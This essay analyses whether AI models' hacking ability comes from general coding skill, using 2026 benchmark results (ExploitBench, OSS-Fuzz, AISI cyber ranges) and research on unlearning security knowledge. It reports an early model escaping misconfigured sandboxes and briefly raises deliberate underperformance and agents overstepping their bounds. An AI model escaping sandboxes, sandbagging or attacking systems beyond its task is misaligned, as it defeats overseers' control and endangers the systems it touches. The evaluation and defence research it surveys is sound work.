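The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a cyber range, a simulated company network, where the attack takes 32 steps from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI thinks this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts.

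The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to one. The model failed to complete another range that simulates industrial equipment. External testers working with Anthropic found a similar limit in a setting closer to the build repair. An early version was very good at escaping its sandbox through configuration mistakes and known flaws, but it found no new way out of a sandbox that was correctly configured and up to date. All these tests directed the model to attack, so they measure skill. What earlier versions did unprompted during Anthropic's internal use raises the separate question of motivation.

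Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated its model's hacking ability, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to settle this in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by combining about 15 security benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

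The disagreement was partly a mix-up over versions. Testers had used both an early version of Mythos Preview and the stronger one that Project Glasswing partners received in April, and the early one was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to tell the two models apart, because both scored near the maximum. Harder tests came out in the following weeks. On ExploitBench, which tests 41 flaws in V8 with normal defences switched on, Mythos Preview gained full control of the program through 21 of them. Cheng and colleagues report that no other model gained full control through any of the flaws in the same setup, although one did through two flaws when run with its developer's own software. According to Epoch AI, the April version also finished AISI's industrial range in three out of ten attempts.

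Epoch AI was much less sure that finding flaws had improved as sharply as exploiting them. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for that much searching. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, allows a comparison because several AI tools had already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four problems that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools.

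Finding flaws is more like ordinary programming than writing exploits is. Models were already good at finding flaws, and they seem to have learned to do it gradually, as one would expect if coding skill carries over to hacking. Their ability to write exploits developed later and suddenly.

### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues write that Claude Mythos Preview's new hacking skills were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars.

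A sudden jump may seem hard to square with general improvement, which is usually gradual. But an exploit is a chain of steps that all have to work, and success on a chain can rise very quickly when success on each step rises slowly. Suppose that an exploit takes 20 steps and that one failure ruins it. The chance of success is then

P(exploit) = p²⁰

where p is the chance of getting any single step right. A model with p = 0.80 succeeds in about 1% of its attempts. With p = 0.95 it succeeds in 36%, and with p = 0.98 in 67%. The numbers are invented, and a real agent can often retry a failed step. Still, a model that became somewhat more reliable at everything could go from almost no exploits to many, without any training on exploits. AISI's results fit this pattern, because the average number of completed steps rose by little more than a third while complete takeovers went from none to three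 in ten.

This reasoning also helps reconcile the strong form of the claim with Opus 4.6, which may have had all the necessary skills but not been reliable enough to string them together. But almost any gap between coding and hacking could be explained this way afterwards. Testing the explanation would require measuring the separate steps of an exploit and checking whether Opus 4.6 could do each of them. ExploitBench partly does this by scoring 16 intermediate abilities. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards could build anything useful out of them inside V8's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of that sandbox. The weaker models were missing whole stages, so unreliability on individual steps can't be the only explanation, unless those stages are themselves long chains of steps.

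Anthropic's statement that it didn't "explicitly train" the model to have these abilities is also ambiguous. It could mean that no training task involved security, or that some did, such as finding and repairing flaws, but nobody was aiming for a model that could break into browsers. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Substantial further training followed. Outsiders can't tell from that description how much security practice the model had.

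### The case for direct training on attacks

The rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model to break into software. This is a guess from outside the company, but there are good reasons to take it seriously.

Attack tasks suit this kind of training almost perfectly. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one, and a program can do the checking. In the Firefox test, it only has to check whether the secret file ended up in the new place. For memory flaws, Carlini and colleagues used a standard tool that distinguishes real bugs from imagined ones without error. Models can also practise on an enormous supply of open-source software. Anthropic already had the containers and agent software from its coding work, and it had built many hacking tests to check its models for danger, which take little extra work to turn into training exercises.

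The other main reason is the pattern of the gains. On this view, Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, a good deal at coding and less at most other things. Training a larger model on more text usually improves every skill modestly, and a much larger gain in one area usually means that the developer worked on that area. Models had made similar leaps in competition mathematics and programming after developers trained them directly on those tasks.

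Anthropic's own results don't fit this picture very well, though. The model scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for school students, up from 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Its score for tracing connections through very long documents full of linked codes roughly doubled, from 38.7% to 80.0%. The small gains were often on tests that left little room for improvement, such as a set of graduate-level science questions on which Opus 4.6 already scored 91.3%. Hacking was therefore one of several areas where performance rose sharply. Someone who favours the direct-training explanation can reply that Anthropic probably trained for mathematics and long documents too. The scores don't rule that out, so the pattern doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

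OpenAI's GPT-5.5 results don't settle the question either. The model was also ahead of the security trend, as one would expect if hacking skill comes with general ability. But OpenAI could have decided to train on attacks at about the same time as Anthropic, for the same reasons.

The two explanations overlap, because training a model directly on hacking only works if it is already a good programmer. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it can't help a model that never succeeds. A model that can read unfamiliar code, run it and debug it will sometimes break something by luck or persistence, and training can build on that. Two exploits in several hundred attempts may be enough for training to get started, particularly if the developer also rewards partial control of the program. Coding skill would then account for most of the model's hacking skill, even if not all of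 it.

Which explanation is correct may not matter to a company running a coding agent today, since the model can write exploits either way, but it matters more to a developer planning the next model. If attack practice caused the jump, the developer can leave it out of training and expect a coding agent that is considerably worse at exploits. That protection may not last, since anyone who can train the model further could add the practice later. If general improvement caused the jump, the developer can avoid it only by giving up the improvement in coding that customers are paying for.

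### Do all abilities rise together?

Anthropic's explanation is more plausible if a model's abilities generally rise and fall together, and there is a lot of evidence that they do. To study this, researchers have borrowed a method from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single number per person that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores.

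The pattern is even stronger in language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. It found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and gives 40 to 60% as the figure for people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a wider mix of tests, the figure is about half. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order. The correlation was nearly as high for pairs from different subjects (0.68) as for pairs from the same subject (0.79).

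There are exceptions. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The study included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, so a single low value is weak evidence. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found one general factor, but some tests with similar content, such as different sets of mathematics questions, were more closely related than that factor could explain.

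The correlations don't show that coding and hacking are both expressions of general ability, or that a developer can't raise one without the other. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more lessons, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child's feet grow.

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Let C be a model's coding score and H its hacking score, both put on a standard scale with a variance of 1, and let G be a common influence, such as the size of the model, on the same scale:

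C = aG + c

H = bG + h

Here a and b measure how strongly each score depends on G, while c and h are the parts specific to coding and to hacking. If c and h are uncorrelated with each other and with G, the correlation between the two scores is a × b, which is 0.81 when a and b are both 0.9. That is higher than the median Epoch AI found, even though in this example practice that raises only c does not improve hacking.

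Model size is the obvious candidate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (G. Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects how big the models are. Psychologists' methods don't account for size because people don't differ in anything comparable. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size separately from ability and fitted it to scores from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model described the scores better than the usual factor method did.

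Release dates have a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a long period will show high correlations, because a 2019 model loses to a 2025 model at practically everything. Budgets matter too, because a well-funded developer can buy both more computing power and training tasks in coding, mathematics, security and anything else that customers want.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities rise together because developers work on each one. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview fits the deep world, while direct training on attacks would fit the contingent one.

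Epoch AI found what it regards as weak evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general component, it found a weaker one on which models scored higher if they were good at agent tasks and lower if they were good at vision and advanced mathematics. This component was only borderline significant. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, since Mythos Preview scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Olympiad, but that score doesn't show whether Anthropic worked on mathematics directly.

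Comparing finished models will probably never show whether hacking skill came from coding skill, because they differ in many ways at once. A better test is Claude Opus 5, released that July, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as not specifically trained for security tasks.

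## Claude Opus 5: a coding model not trained on security tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, three and a half months after it announced Mythos Preview. The model improved most over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, at coding as an agent, operating a computer and long office tasks. Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any hacking skill "likely comes from general improvements in capability". Opus 5 is therefore the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on the inseparability claim, because Anthropic improved the model's coding without deliberately training it to hack, then measured how well it could hack.

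### Suppressing a skill and not teaching it

Anthropic had first taken a more active approach with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, by trying to reduce the model's security skill during training while leaving its other skills alone. This could not work if coding and hacking were a single skill.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic ranks Opus 4.7 above Sonnet 5 at security work but far below Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also kept request filters on Opus 4.7, which it would hardly have needed if the attempt had removed the skill.

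The models before and after Opus 4.7 give a rough idea of how fast the line was improving. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, according to Anthropic, up from 74% for Opus 4.6. Growth could have been slow because Anthropic was holding the skill back or because the test had become too easy. Measuring how much skill the attempt removed would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the same way but without it.

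Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic chose not to train Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks. Leaving these tasks out only withholds practice, so the model keeps what it has read and loses little or no coding skill. Suppression means counteracting what a model has already learned from its training text, which risks damaging related skills such as debugging.

Sources differ on exactly what Anthropic left out of the training. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes the omission as direct training on offensive tasks, while Anthropic's own wording covers cybersecurity tasks in general. Only Anthropic's description would rule out an exercise in patching a known flaw. The broader reading is better because Anthropic's wording is first-hand. But the word "deliberately" leaves open the possibility that ordinary coding tasks included some security exercises, since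 many bugs that maintainers ask people to fix are also vulnerabilities, labelled or not.

### What each test asks for

Anthropic switched off its filters for these tests, so the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than what customers can get them to do.

OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, comes closest to measuring whether a model can find new flaws. It takes its targets from a Google service that constantly feeds odd inputs to open-source programs to see whether they crash. The model gets a fully patched program and one entry point, a piece of code through which inputs reach the program, but no hint about where a flaw might be. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. A model scores 0.2 if it makes the program mishandle memory and crash, and 0.4 if it can write to memory that should be off limits. Higher scores require more control over where and what it writes.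 A full score of 1.0 requires taking control of what the program does next.

ExploitBench gives the model much more help. For each of the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed it, which shows where the flaw is. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at every flaw in each of two modes, or 410 runs per model. In one mode, each attempt ran uninterrupted. In the other, the test software told the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early. A full exploit lets an attacker run any code. The checker rearranges memory several times so that an exploit can't succeed by relying on one leaked address.

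The Firefox test, which Mythos Preview also took, starts from known crashes. A model earns half marks for controlling a register, one of the small slots where a processor keeps the values it is working on.

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests models on complete cyberattacks. The model attacks a simulated network where the monitoring responds to its actions and some simulated employees are more alert than others. It has to choose between attack routes, stay within constraints and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular based the scenarios on real incidents but wrote them from scratch and keeps them private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

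### The scores

The table shows Opus 5 between its predecessor and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the version on general sale, is Mythos 5 with filters. The rows run from the measure where Opus 5 came closest to Mythos 5 to the one where it was furthest behind.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
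|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any finding | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least half marks | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 97% |
| ExploitBench: average abilities shown, out of 16, with reminders | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
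| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The table uses 61.5% for the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 scored, as Anthropic reported in the Mythos 5 system card. Six weeks later, in the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave the figure as 38.5%. That is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found nothing, since the two numbers add up to exactly 100. Measured from 61.5%, the ability to find flaws rose by a little under a third in one release, whereas using 38.5% would make it appear to have doubled.

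### What rose without security training

Every score in the table rose from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Full exploits increased from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. Anthropic left security tasks out of training for both models, so the gains didn't come from a change in that policy.

Anthropic did not optimise Sonnet 5 for security either, and the model produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of CyScenarioBench. Three models without targeted security training ranged from no full exploits to 99. Something other than practice at hacking made the difference, and coding is an obvious candidate because it is among the areas where Opus 5 improved most. This supports the weak form of the inseparability claim, that training one skill improves the other. In one respect, it is better evidence than any comparison with a Mythos model, because it doesn't depend on guessing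 how Anthropic trained Mythos.

Opus 5 had also caught up with Mythos Preview on some of these tests. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview showed an average of 9.90 abilities, while Opus 5 showed 9.62 in uninterrupted runs and 10.14 with reminders. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found something in 79.4% of targets, against 76.7% for Mythos Preview, but it achieved only 4 full exploits against 12. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general release because of its security skills, and within four months a model without deliberate security training had matched much of them.

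AISI had already suggested that this was a general pattern. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it concluded that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, without explicit training, according to The Decoder. But AISI was judging from the outside, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have trained on attacks without announcing it. For Opus 5, Anthropic has at least made a statement about the training.

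### What lagged behind

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and at the early stages of exploiting them, but was clearly behind at finishing an exploit. These results partly fit both Yudkowsky's argument, which implies that hacking skill will rise closely with coding skill, and Drexler's and Ngo's arguments, which imply that specialised work such as exploit writing will lag.

The lag does not have to mean that Opus 5 lacked some special hacking ability. In the 20-step exploit imagined earlier, a model whose chance of getting each step right is r times another's will succeed r²⁰ times as often:

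Ratio of exploits = r²⁰, so r = (ratio of exploits)^(1/20)

For the ExploitBench ratio of 0.75, r is about 0.986, so being 1.4% less reliable at each step would be enough to lose a quarter of the exploits. For the OSS-Fuzz ratio of 0.31, r is about 0.94. Real exploits vary in length and allow retries, so these values of r aren't measurements, but they show that a modest shortfall in general reliability could produce gaps of this size.

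The gap was wider on tests that gave less help. Opus 5 produced 75% as many exploits as Mythos 5 when it had the patch that pointed to the flaw, 59% as many when it had to work out which of a pile of crashes were useful, and 31% as many when it had to find the flaw itself. Perhaps attack practice mainly teaches a model which flaws are worth pursuing. But the tests also differ in other ways, and the last figure compares only 4 full exploits with 13. Two equally good models would split 17 exploits at least that unevenly by chance about one time in 20.

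The Firefox figure has a different weakness, which is that Opus 5's 131 successes may come from only a few flaws in the browser. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes on that test used the same two. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may mostly reflect how reliably each model could exploit a few flaws.

Extra time also seems to have helped Mythos 5 more than Opus 5. In the version of ExploitGym that Anthropic used, models try to exploit 869 known flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reads the results as close after two hours, with Opus 5 behind after six. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which makes close comparisons less reliable.

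Opus 5's near-tie with Mythos 5 in finding flaws is less impressive than it looks, because the test may no longer be able to tell strong models apart. Scores have stayed between 77% and 80% since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, wrote more exploits than any of these models but found something in only 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5 could therefore be considerably better than Opus 5 at finding difficult flaws without scoring much higher. Opus 4.8 scored well below this range, though, so the test does show that Opus 5 improved a lot.

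Opus 5 starts the Firefox test with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and it earns half marks for gaining control of a register, which is the beginning of an exploit. Anthropic also counts those half marks as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws, but the 97% in the table is better read as evidence that the early part of exploit writing came without targeted training too.

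### Results on simulated networks

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It concluded that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the system card.

The first range, The Last Ones, is the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over completely. Opus 5 took it over in 8 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. Two more successes in ten attempts could easily be luck, so the two models are probably about equal.

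Doing Life is a newer range with some basic defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, old and insecure protocols are off, and machines sign their traffic to prevent tampering. No model has completed all 23 steps. Opus 5 got the furthest, reaching step 22, one step beyond the best attempts by the two Mythos models, but it completed fewer steps than they did on average.

The third range, Cooling Tower, is the industrial one. Only Mythos Preview has completed it. Opus 5 collected three of the five flags in its best attempts. On average, it completed fewer steps than Mythos Preview but more than Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 is much better at writing exploits.

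The difference from the exploit tests probably comes from what the ranges contain. AISI fills them with weaknesses common in real organisations: outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. Server administrators deal with all of these, and an agent gets practice with them whenever it repairs a build or a server. The ability to write a new exploit for a browser engine matters much less in these ranges.

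This matters more to the team with the failing build than the number of Firefox exploits, because an agent that finds a reused password or a misconfigured machine doesn't need a new exploit. AISI's evidence suggests that leaving security tasks out of training did little or nothing to protect against this kind of attack. The OSS-Fuzz result is more reassuring for a team that has set up its container correctly and keeps it up to date. Opus 5 got a full exploit against 4 of about 830 fully patched targets, although those targets were open-source programs in general, not container software.

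As with Mythos Preview, AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the model can already access. It also gives the model a starting point and an objective, so the model does not have to choose a target or gain initial access itself. But AISI thinks the models would probably do better with more tokens.

The gap was wider on CyScenarioBench, where the monitoring does respond. Opus 5 succeeded 72% as often as Mythos 5 there. This could mean that models don't learn to work against opposition well from ordinary engineering, but the evidence is weak because the benchmark has only nine challenges and the gap amounts to a little more than one of them.

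A test from outside both organisations covers attacks on web software. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 private exercises in which the agent gets no source code or hints and must complete all four stages of an attack. As of 25 November 2026, Opus 5 was first with 22, one ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 12. So Opus 5 can compete with the other ranked models even when it can't read the code. The ranking doesn't include a Mythos model or Opus 4.8, and BB Arena also sells similar exercises for training AI, so it has an interest in models having room to improve.

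### Did Mythos 5 practise attacks?

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 tests the effect of security training only if Mythos 5 had such training, and Anthropic has not said that it did. Anthropic describes how it trained Mythos 5 in the same general terms it uses for Mythos Preview and Opus 5, and mentions no security tasks. Its description for Mythos 5.1 is just as general. Anthropic said it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview's security skills, but it is unclear whether that also applies to later models.

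Mythos 5 may have been trained on security tasks. Anthropic says that it didn't train Opus 5 on these tasks and didn't optimise Sonnet 5 for them, but it makes no such statement when it introduces Mythos 5's results. SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploits as deliberate, which would make sense only if Mythos 5 had received something that Opus 5 had not. But in the system card, Anthropic uses its training choice to explain where Opus 5's hacking skill came from, and doesn't say that the choice caused the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

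If Mythos 5 did have security training, the gap would come partly from that training and partly from any general advantage Mythos 5 had. The general advantage was small on many tests. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research skill and as comparable or even slightly ahead on many other evaluations. The two models would then be about equal at most things but unequal at finishing exploits, which would suggest that the security training made the difference. Leaving it out would account for the loss of at most about 40% of the Firefox exploits and 70% of the OSS-Fuzz ones, and for very little loss on weakly defended networks. A developer could also leave out security training to get a coding agent that is worse at exploits, though it would still be able to attack.

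If Mythos 5 had no security training either, the gap would have to come from something else, such as size. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but it sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, because larger models cost more to run. A larger model might do better at the long tasks with little room for error that exploits require, while scoring about the same on easier tests. The lag would then reflect general ability, and it would no longer count against even the strong form of the inseparability claim.

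### Other ways to learn hacking

A model can learn about security without being trained on security tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, design, training data or methods, so outsiders can't check how much it learned about security in other ways.

Ordinary debugging is probably the most important of these. A program that reads past the end of a list may crash, and a developer who wants to fix it has to find the input that causes the crash and work out what happened in memory. The first rung of OSS-Fuzz requires the agent to cause the same kind of crash. An agent with thousands of hours of practice at repairing such programs has therefore practised the first stage of an attack, even if none of that practice was labelled as security work. This overlap is the proposed mechanism behind the inseparability claim, so it isn't really a flaw in the experiment.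 It would also explain why skill carried over better at the beginning of an exploit than at the end.

Training text is more of a problem for the experiment. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, a month after Carlini and colleagues described how Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws. By then, developers had also published patches for the flaws in several of these tests. If accounts of the exploits reached the training data, Opus 5 may have learned techniques that earlier models had to work out for themselves. Coding skill could then explain less of its improvement over Opus 4.8 than it appears to. The private scenarios in CyScenarioBench are less open to this problem, and the improvement there was smaller, from 24.4% for Opus 4.8 to 33.7% for Opus 5.

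Opus 5 could also have learned security skills from other models, because part of its training data came from them. Anthropic doesn't say which models or what kind of material. If the data included solutions to programming problems written by a Mythos model, Opus 5 could have picked up habits that Mythos had learned from attacking software, such as checking what happens when a number gets too large. Opus 5 would then have gained some of the benefit of security training without training on any security tasks. It would take a full list of the training data to rule this out.

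These possibilities concern how the skill arose and don't change how much of it Opus 5 has. The scores are more likely to understate that skill than overstate it, because a model may do better with more time or better tools. A model could also score low by underperforming on purpose, though Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no case of this.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and writes that it matches or exceeds both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every security test in its system card. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, in 245 of 250 attempts on Firefox, and on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets. Opus 5's figures on the same tests were 99, 131 and 4. The Opus line therefore went from clearly behind the Mythos models at exploits to level with the best of them in 60 days. Anthropic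 still saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack.

Anthropic's summary of Opus 5's security results begins with the decision not to train the model on security tasks. Its summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't mention whether that model was trained on them. If Anthropic left those tasks out again, Opus 5.5 is much better evidence for the inseparability claim than Opus 5 was, because the lag in exploit writing disappeared as the model improved at everything else. If Anthropic included them, the same scores would suggest that a good coding model needs only a little practice to become an excellent exploit writer.

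## Unlearning and request filters: two attempts to separate hacking from coding

Leaving security tasks out of training only withholds practice. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5, and the model could still carry out attacks. Developers have two other ways to offer a model that codes but doesn't hack. They can try to remove security knowledge the model already has, which researchers call unlearning, or they can leave the model unchanged and filter users' requests. In the formula for overstepping, unlearning lowers capability and filtering lowers opportunity. Only unlearning directly tests the claim that the two skills are inseparable, because it works only if the model loses its hacking skill and keeps its coding skill.

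### Making a model forget

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents several thousand multiple-choice questions meant to measure what models know about biological, chemical and computer attacks. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about closely related knowledge instead. The computer security questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target, through preparing and launching an exploit, to keeping control of the machine afterwards. Many test factual knowledge, such as what a well-known hacking tool does. Some require the model to reason about source code or produce a very simple exploit.

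The same researchers developed an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU retrains three of the layers, fairly early in the network. On texts about hacking, it pushes the activations towards a large and meaningless value, which leaves the later layers with little they can use. On ordinary texts, it keeps the activations close to what they were. The training minimises a total made of two terms:

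forget term = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in hacking texts

retain term = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in ordinary texts

total = forget term + α × retain term

Here h(t) stands for the activations of the model being changed and h₀(t) for those of the original. The direction u is random but fixed, c sets the target size of the activations, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else. Li and colleagues took the hacking texts from GitHub and the ordinary ones from Wikipedia. They didn't train on the test questions, because they wanted the model to forget a whole subject, not just particular answers.

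On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the security score fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, only fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three older methods did much worse. The most effective of them brought the security score down to 35.0% but cut the MMLU score to 40.7%. RMU gave similar results on two larger models:

| Test | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after | Mixtral-8x7B before | Mixtral-8x7B after |
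|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP security questions | 49.7% | 29.0% | 52.0% | 30.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6% | 70.6% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| MMLU, college computer science | 63% | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| MMLU, computer security | 84% | 46% | 80% | 58% |

Unlearning mostly preserved knowledge of computer science, but not of introductory computer security. Yi-34B's score on that subject fell 38 points, nearly two thirds of its margin over guessing. Li and colleagues say this removed too much, because they wanted to take out attack knowledge and leave the basics. An agent that repairs builds needs some of those basics to deal with credentials, permissions and rejected logins.

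The researchers also tested the unlearning method on school and university subjects that there was no safety reason to remove. Unlearning law cut Zephyr-7B's jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%, while unlearning economics cut its econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%. So the damage to a related subject depends on how closely it is related to the one removed, and on these tests college computer science was only fairly distantly related to hacking.

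This is evidence against the strong form of the inseparability claim, at least for textbook knowledge. But the comparison uses computer science questions, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the models could still repair software. A model might lose some of its ability to trace a crash and still know what a sorting algorithm is.

Later methods aim to be more precise. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), methods like RMU disturb activations without regard to which features they carry, although a network stores different kinds of knowledge in overlapping parts of its representations. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that greatly lowered scores on offensive security questions but had minimal effect on general knowledge and on harmless computing questions chosen to be close to the forbidden ones.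 RMU had damaged this kind of harmless computing knowledge, so the overlap that Li and colleagues found was partly a weakness of their method. The test again consists of questions and answers, so it doesn't show how well the model could debug or attack a program.

### Does the knowledge come back?

Li and colleagues also tested whether retraining would undo the unlearning. They applied the first version of their method to a small model, then trained it further on the security texts they had chosen for it to forget, and its security score recovered. This result doesn't show whether the method had hidden the knowledge or deleted it, because those texts could have taught it to the model again.

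RMU's design suggests that it mostly hides knowledge. It leaves the later layers unchanged, so they could probably still contribute to an answer about exploits if they received usable input. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to pick out the right answers from the activations at each layer, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. But scrambled activations would make a simple classifier fail whether or not the later layers were intact.

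There is a clearer sign that another family of methods, which work on the probabilities of a model's outputs, hides knowledge instead of removing it. Tian and Zhou warn in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* that fine-tuning on unrelated, safe data can undo these methods' effect. Such data can't teach a model about hacking, so any hacking knowledge that returns must have been in the network all along. If this applies to a model a company has downloaded, the company could accidentally restore the model's security knowledge by fine-tuning it on company code.

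This weakness matters less when a developer keeps the model on its own servers, because customers never hold the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the developer can apply unlearning as the last step before release. An agent repairing a build in a container also doesn't normally retrain itself. So unlearning could still help against an agent that oversteps its bounds, even if it can't stop a determined person who has the weights.

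### Facts and skills

A low WMDP score means a model probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need. According to Li and colleagues, a high score doesn't mean the model could carry out an attack, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. The opposite problem is more serious for a coding agent, which may have lost the facts but kept the ability to read unfamiliar code and test guesses about it.

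Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD using ordinary debugging and a few facts that network programmers need to know. To remove this debugging skill from a model, a developer would need texts that use it in attacks but not in debugging, and there may be very few of those.

Facts are also easier to replace. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an agent with tools can pick up new information while it works. The build-repair agent has at least some internet access, so it may be able to look up the manual for a hacking tool. If it can still follow the manual, making it unlearn the contents removes very little of its ability.

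Two other methods try to separate hacking knowledge from coding knowledge during training rather than afterwards. A developer can filter out text about attacks before training. Gradient routing trains the model on all the text but confines what it learns from selected texts to one part of the network, which the developer can later delete. Both could be more thorough than unlearning, because the rest of the network would never have relied on the removed knowledge. But the developer has to decide which texts are about security, and a detailed report of a memory bug is useful for both debugging and attacking. A strict filter would remove such reports and probably make the model worse at fixing crashes, while a lenient one would leave in details that help with attacks.

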